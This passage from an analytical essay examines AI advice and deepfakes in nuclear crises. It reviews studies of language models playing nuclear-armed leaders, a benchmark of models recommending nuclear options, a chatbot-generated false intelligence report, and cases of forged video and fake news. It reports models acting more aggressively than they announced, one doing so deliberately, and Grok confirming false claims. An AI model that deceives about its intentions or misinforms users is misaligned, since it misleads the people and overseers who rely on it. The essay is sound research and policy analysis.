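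The most relevant study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military participants had better-calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper concludes that training can reduce this bias, and that the older literature on crisis decisions may have been too pessimistic in treating such biases as nearly fixed. It also warns that standing procedures could require well-trained people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

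That warning fits the ship incident, where procedure seems to have failed along with the analyst. CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Even recipients who were properly skeptical of chatbots could have acted on the report if nobody told them a chatbot was involved. An experiment whose participants know their advice comes from a machine does not cover this case.

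Advisers and leaders also differ in how they respond to AI. Johnson cites research in which people with little exposure to AI tended to distrust it, while those with moderate familiarity often relied on it too much. In a separate article, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, 2026), he argues that a leader's style of thinking matters as much as how the system works. Flexible leaders who think in probabilities and rigid ones who follow a doctrine may respond quite differently to the same advice. If so, there is no general answer to how much influence a machine will have in a crisis.

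### Models in the leaders' seats

Another way to study machine advice is to test whether the machines themselves misperceive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at once. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a number that the models never saw. Nuclear signaling was 125, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

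Payne reports that the models misread each other in ways that support Jervis, but his figures need careful interpretation. He subtracts the predicted action from the actual one, so a positive error means the opponent escalated more than the model predicted.

| Model | Average error when the forecast was too low | Average error over all forecasts | Average size of error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
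| GPT-5.2 | +135 | +43 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +172 | −6 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +179 | −55 | 149 |

The first column of figures, which Payne labels "optimism bias", includes only the turns on which a model guessed too low. It could not have come out negative, so it makes all three models look overly optimistic. A model that guessed 100 points too low half the time and 100 points too high the other half would score +100 here and have no overall bias. The middle column shows the direction of the errors. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, Gemini tended to overestimate them, and Claude had no notable tendency either way. Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, and only Gemini fits that pattern. The comparison is loose, since the models were predicting actions and Jervis was writing mainly about intentions.

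The models' written reasoning shows misperceptions closer to those Jervis described. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every match against the other two models. When a deadline meant certain defeat unless it escalated, it did so sharply and won six of eight matches. Its opponents had come to expect restraint and were slow to adjust. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted another empty threat. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Claude's reasoning shows that the habit was deliberate.

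Some of the escalation came from the rules. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so a model that made a concession would normally lose territory. That no model ever made one is therefore less surprising than Payne suggests. In one scenario, both players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, which built in crisis instability. The software also kept dramatic betrayals in the models' memory longer than other events, to imitate human memory, so the models did not develop that bias by themselves. With 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the results.

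The game shows that models can form a fixed picture of an opponent and then badly mispredict its actions. Its main limitation is that no people took part, so it doesn't show whether a president would take a model's advice or would have predicted better without it. The models are also now out of date.

A newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to advice. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

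The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official with a strong belief can therefore easily find support for it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Looking at all five answers would be more useful, because it would show the official that the model's advice is inconsistent.

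The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. The difference could be a bias similar to the human habit of fitting evidence to an existing image, or it could be appropriate advice, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues say that their design cannot tell which. The comparison also does not show how models judge an adversary. Testing that would require keeping the advised country fixed, changing the name of its rival, and checking whether models rate the same troop movement as more threatening when a distrusted country makes it.

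### The case for asking a machine

International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. In Johnson's summary, they argue that AI's detached analysis could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand the other side's point of view and find more room for restraint. This could help correct the error Jervis thought most dangerous, the assumption that one's own peaceful intentions are obvious. A leader could ask a model to describe an American naval exercise as a worried Chinese general would see it, and get an answer in seconds, without the career concerns that might influence a human adviser.

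Jervis wanted dissenters to have a real stake in the unpopular view. A model has no such stake, and if it leans toward the user's opinion, it may argue the other side weakly. Still, most leaders probably hear too little of the other side's case, and even a mediocre version could be better than none. AI can also settle simple factual questions. Johnson mentions reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

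People don't always rush to follow the machine. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players took longer to decide because they stopped to question the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson considers this a danger because commanders in a crisis need to decide quickly. How dangerous a delay is depends on the decision. Ten minutes may be all the time there is after a missile warning, but spending another hour checking a suspicious ship does little harm, and a closer look stopped the boarding. Leaders also need time to back down at the last minute, as Jervis expected them to.

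Military officials disagree about whether AI should give troops more time. In Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an unnamed Pentagon official describes tools that help troops find targets and strike them faster, while officials at Special Operations Command describe AI as a way to give troops more time to focus. The analyst in the ship incident worked for the same command, so people evidently don't always use the time AI saves for checking.

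The best-known case of a person overruling a warning machine occurred on September 26, 1983, and did not involve AI. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He believed that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

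Petrov interpreted an ambiguous report through what he already believed, as Jervis said everyone does. The belief helped him correct the machine because it happened to be sound, and because it gave him a reason to think that five missiles more likely meant a fault than an attack. It would have helped him much less if the screen had shown hundreds. American warning computers did display a massive Soviet attack in November 1979, because of a training program. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

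In both cases, people had a second source that the first had not influenced. The chatbot in the ship incident merged public information and intercepts into one conclusion, and the report sent out looked like any other. A decision-support system that keeps its sources separate and shows where they disagree would make it easier for the next duty officer to catch a mistake.

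## Can a deepfake trigger or worsen a military crisis?

The false report about the Chinese ship was an accident, but someone could deceive a government on purpose. A forger might release a video of a general ordering an attack, and leaders in a crisis might have little time to check whether it was real. Deepfakes have already fooled newspapers, television channels and many people during wars. There is no public evidence that any government has ordered military action because of a deepfake.

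A forgery can do harm even if a leader doesn't believe it. If the public believes it, the leader may find it harder to back down. And once people know forgeries are common, they may dismiss a real warning or peace offer as fake.

### What cheap forgery changes

In Jervis's terms, a video of a general giving an order used to be close to an index, because it was very hard to make unless the general had said the words. Now that almost anyone can fake such a video, it is closer to a signal, like a diplomat's promise. This is an inference from Jervis's definitions, not an argument he made.

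Others have made similar points without using Jervis's terms. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*, wrote that recordings let people witness an event firsthand, so they don't have to decide whether to trust someone else's account. The philosopher Regina Rini has argued that recordings also discourage people from lying about an event, because a video of it could contradict them.

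Paris and Donovan are more skeptical in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. They point out that successful deception has never required advanced technology, and they deny that new media inherently change how evidence works. They are right that recordings were never perfect evidence, but how hard they are to fake still matters.

To use invented numbers, suppose a video of a rival general ordering an attack is 20 times more likely to appear if the order is real than if it is not. A leader who thought there was a 1 percent chance of an attack should raise that estimate to about 17 percent after seeing the video, while one who already thought the chance was 50 percent should raise it to about 95 percent.

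If forgeries become so common that the video is only twice as likely to appear when the order is real, the estimates should rise only to about 2 percent and 67 percent. A fairly small chance of forgery is enough to do this. Suppose a real order would leak on video 20 percent of the time, and a misleading video would turn up 1 percent of the time when there was no order. If there is also a 15 percent chance that somebody fakes a video, whether or not there is an order, then a video goes from being 20 times as likely when the order is real to only about twice as likely.

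The same video is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis. A leader who already thinks an attack is 50 percent likely will raise that estimate to 67 percent even after fully allowing for forgery, and to 95 percent if they forget that the video could be forged. Jervis's account of belief suggests that leaders who expect an attack may also find the video more convincing because it shows what they expected. They would then mistakenly count the same belief twice, once in their starting estimate and again in judging the recording.

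Forgery also weakens reassurance. Suppose a leader who puts the chance of an attack at 50 percent sees a video of the rival president ordering troops back to barracks. If such a video is 20 times more likely to appear when no attack is coming than when one is, the leader's estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If forgery makes it only twice as likely, the estimate should fall only to 33 percent. Jervis thought that a state in a nuclear crisis has to convince its adversary that it neither plans nor expects a war, and easy forgery makes this harder.

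### The defense minister who believed a fake story

The clearest case of a senior official believing a forgery involved a fake news article rather than a deepfake. According to Egypt Independent, the website AWD News published an article on December 20, 2016, in which Israel supposedly threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Late on December 23, Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." Israel's defense ministry answered less than a day later that the quotation was false. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organization, Asif deleted his tweet. Neither country took any known military step.

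The forgery was poor. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defense minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. Asif had time to check the story, which had been online for three days. But a government's own experts can expose a forgery only if the minister asks them, and a Pakistani foreign ministry official complained afterward that Asif did not seem to have consulted anyone, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*.

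Pakistan and Israel were not in a confrontation at the time, so the mistake did little harm. It might have done much more if Asif had believed a similar story about India while Indian forces were on alert.

### The forged surrender in Ukraine

On March 16, 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24. They put messages falsely attributed to President Zelensky on its news ticker, and a deepfake of him telling soldiers to lay down their arms appeared briefly on its website. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) says that Zelensky quickly debunked the video and that Ukrainians ridiculed its quality. No Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of it.

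Ukraine was unusually well prepared. Its military intelligence agency had warned about such videos earlier that month, and Zelensky was free to film a reply. In Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness credits the warnings and the fast denial with slowing the video's spread in the West. A leader in hiding, or one whose communications had been cut off by an attack, could not have replied so easily.

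Users of the Russian social network VKontakte spread the surrender messages. Some Russian commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted the video himself in desperation and then changed his mind. Jervis's theory would predict this, because people who believed that Ukraine was close to collapse could fit Zelensky's denial into that belief as easily as the video.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7, India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for about four days. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the fighting. Of the 437 it examined on X, only 73 carried one of the platform's corrective notes.

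Most of the deception was low-tech. The most common method on both sides was to relabel old or unrelated footage, such as clips of Israeli strikes on Gaza. But some AI-generated fakes also reached large audiences, including an image of a ruined cricket stadium in Rawalpindi that had 9.6 million views.

The most successful deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that someone had added a fake voice to a real press conference from December 2024. The Times of India, The Statesman, the Free Press Journal and News18 Bangla all reported the admission as real, then later deleted or rewrote their stories. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune debunked the video in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. The Indian fact-checker BOOM had debunked it by the next afternoon in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To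 Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (Chatterjee, 2025).

Officials spread falsehoods as well. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a report of a naval attack on Karachi that used an image from a 2023 drill. Indian television also announced that Indian troops had entered Pakistan. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* reports that when people asked the chatbot Grok about such claims, its answers often wrongly supported them. There is no sign that either government used these reports to choose targets or order an attack. Pakistan's army could tell without Indian television whether Indian troops had crossed the border. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* concludes that both governments tried to calibrate escalation and had some success.

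The fakes probably had more effect on the public. *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink* (Khan, 2025) describes a loop in which journalists broadcast false posts from X, and users then reposted the broadcasts as proof. When the ceasefire came, many Indians who had heard that their side was decisively winning turned against Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri. He locked his account because of the abuse directed at him and his daughter.

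The anger at Misri shows that false reports of victory can make peace unpopular. But it came after the ceasefire, so it is weak evidence that forgeries limited what India's leaders could do in 2025, although the next official who has to announce a ceasefire may remember it. The anger also had other causes, including a disagreement about the Pahalgam attack that neither side needed a deepfake to reach. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners from both countries, finds that from the start Indians saw the attack as terrorism backed by Pakistan, while Pakistanis saw it as a "false flag", an attack staged to justify India's strikes.

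### When real evidence looks fake

The 2026 Iran war produced many forgeries. In September, people were sharing an AI-generated video of a burning American aircraft carrier as footage of a new Iranian strike, although it had been online since at least March (Lead Stories, *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack*, 2026). In November, President Trump posted an AI-generated video of American soldiers praying on a runway (Willis, *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*, 2026). Fact-checkers had identified it as fake in April. Trump may not have cared whether the video was real, and it had no bearing on any military decision, but it shows that a fake can reach a president's account months after being exposed.

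The war also showed that people can dismiss true information as fake. On February 28, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a similar problem in June 2025, when many Tehran residents doubted genuine Israeli warnings of coming strikes while forged alerts circulated alongside real ones. Iranians already distrusted both governments, so AI was only part of the reason.

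Because deepfakes exist, someone caught on a real video can claim that it is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". In five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could escape real scandals by calling the reports misinformation. The tactic won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake video was easy to make. People may still have treated video as an index, and the tactic might work better now.

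People are bad at spotting fakes. A 2024 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues, covering 56 papers and about 86,000 participants, found an average accuracy of about 55 percent, where guessing would give 50. Training and other aids raised it to about 65 percent. Neither the review nor the scandal experiments measured support for military force, and their participants, unlike national leaders, could not consult an intelligence service.

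### Could a third party start a nuclear war?

During the Cold War, strategists worried about "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party would provoke the United States and the Soviet Union into fighting each other. No such war happened, but in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson argues that AI makes one more plausible because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to try to start it.

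In one of his fictional scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake of a second state's commanders planning a surprise attack on a third. The hackers leak it into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The third state strikes first, and the second escalates because it fears losing its leaders. In another scenario, false satellite images appear to show a rival moving its mobile nuclear launchers.

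Such a plot works only if analysts accept the forgery, nobody successfully checks it with the other side, and leaders decide that striking is safer than waiting. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose the false images or that the accused state might explain itself through a back channel.

Third parties can also start crises with armed attacks. At an event recorded in the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), panelist Salma Shaheen said that non-state actors had triggered every crisis between India and Pakistan since both acquired nuclear weapons. The 1999 Kargil war is an exception, since many of the infiltrators were Pakistani soldiers, but the 2025 Pahalgam attack later fit the pattern she described.

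A forgery might be most effective when it follows a real attack. Suppose that after an attack like the one at Pahalgam, someone released a fake recording of Pakistani officers planning it. India could not check the recording by direct observation, the way Pakistan could check a report of an invasion by looking at the border. Pakistan would deny the recording whether or not it was genuine, so India would learn little from the denial. Forgeries about who ordered something, or what a government intends, are much harder to disprove than forgeries of events that satellites and radar can detect.

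### Would a deepfake survive a check?

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, is the best-known warning about deepfakes and nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone, and would have only minutes to decide if missiles seemed to be on their way. Officials would try to verify the attack using satellite data, but they would also look at foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media, where a forgery could mislead them. Dumbacher suggests that an American leader who had seen a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

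Governments can check a video against their own intelligence. A fake video cannot put missiles on a radar screen, and the officers who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 looked for confirmation from other sensors. A deepfake alone is therefore unlikely to cause the United States or Russia to launch.

A deepfake is more worrying if it coincides with a technical fault, because two pieces of evidence that would not be very alarming alone can be alarming together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president thinks there is a 1 percent chance of attack, and then receives an alarm that is ten times more likely in a real attack than otherwise. The estimate should rise to about 9 percent. But if the president has already seen the forged attack order and believed it, the estimate was 17 percent before the alarm and rises to about 67 percent after it.

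Some governments also have weaker intelligence than others, and secret data is not always safe. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports him saying that his own staff had played pranks on him with AI, and that outsiders probably could not have told the results from real recordings. He said the government was working to protect its data from AI agents that might alter it. Bradley gave no example of a forgery that had changed a military decision, and he thought AI was also helping his forces combine sources faster.

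### Hotlines, authentication and delay

A hotline lets the accused government answer quickly and in private. India and Pakistan have one between their senior military operations officers, who used it to agree on the ceasefire of May 10, 2025. But Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) says that the two countries have no arrangement for sharing and checking suspected fakes, and proposes a joint mechanism. Washington and Beijing agreed on a defense telephone link in 2008, although Dumbacher writes that the United States has a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing. China doesn't always answer, and it declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

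Even when someone answers, "we gave no such order" is only a signal, because a state preparing to attack would say the same. The denial is more convincing if the other side can also see the state doing something that would put it at a disadvantage if it were lying, such as leaving its mobile launchers in their garages.

A government can attach a hard-to-forge digital signature to its official videos so that others can check where they came from. This would help others recognize authentic warnings and reassurances, although it would not show that they were sincere. It would help little with a supposedly leaked attack order, because a real secret recording would also be unsigned. A missing signature would therefore not prove that the recording was fake.

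Detection software is useful but hard to rely on. Khan argues that searching for earlier copies of an image no longer works on freshly generated fakes. Alt News traced the Pakistani spokesman's video that way, but only because the forger had reused real pictures. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, prefers institutional safeguards to digital ones. Dumbacher suggests practical institutional safeguards, such as telling policymakers when AI has generated or altered a piece of intelligence, as the agency that analyzes American satellite images already does.

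Delay may be the most useful remedy, because the fakes of 2016, 2022 and 2025 were each exposed within days at most, the first by Israel's defense ministry, the second by Zelensky himself and the third by fact-checkers. Dumbacher suggests requiring a president to consult congressional leaders before striking first, or giving intelligence officers a set time to validate the evidence. There is often time for this. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. The United States can wait even under attack, because its submarines would survive to retaliate. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has less reason to wait, so a forged attack order would be most dangerous there.
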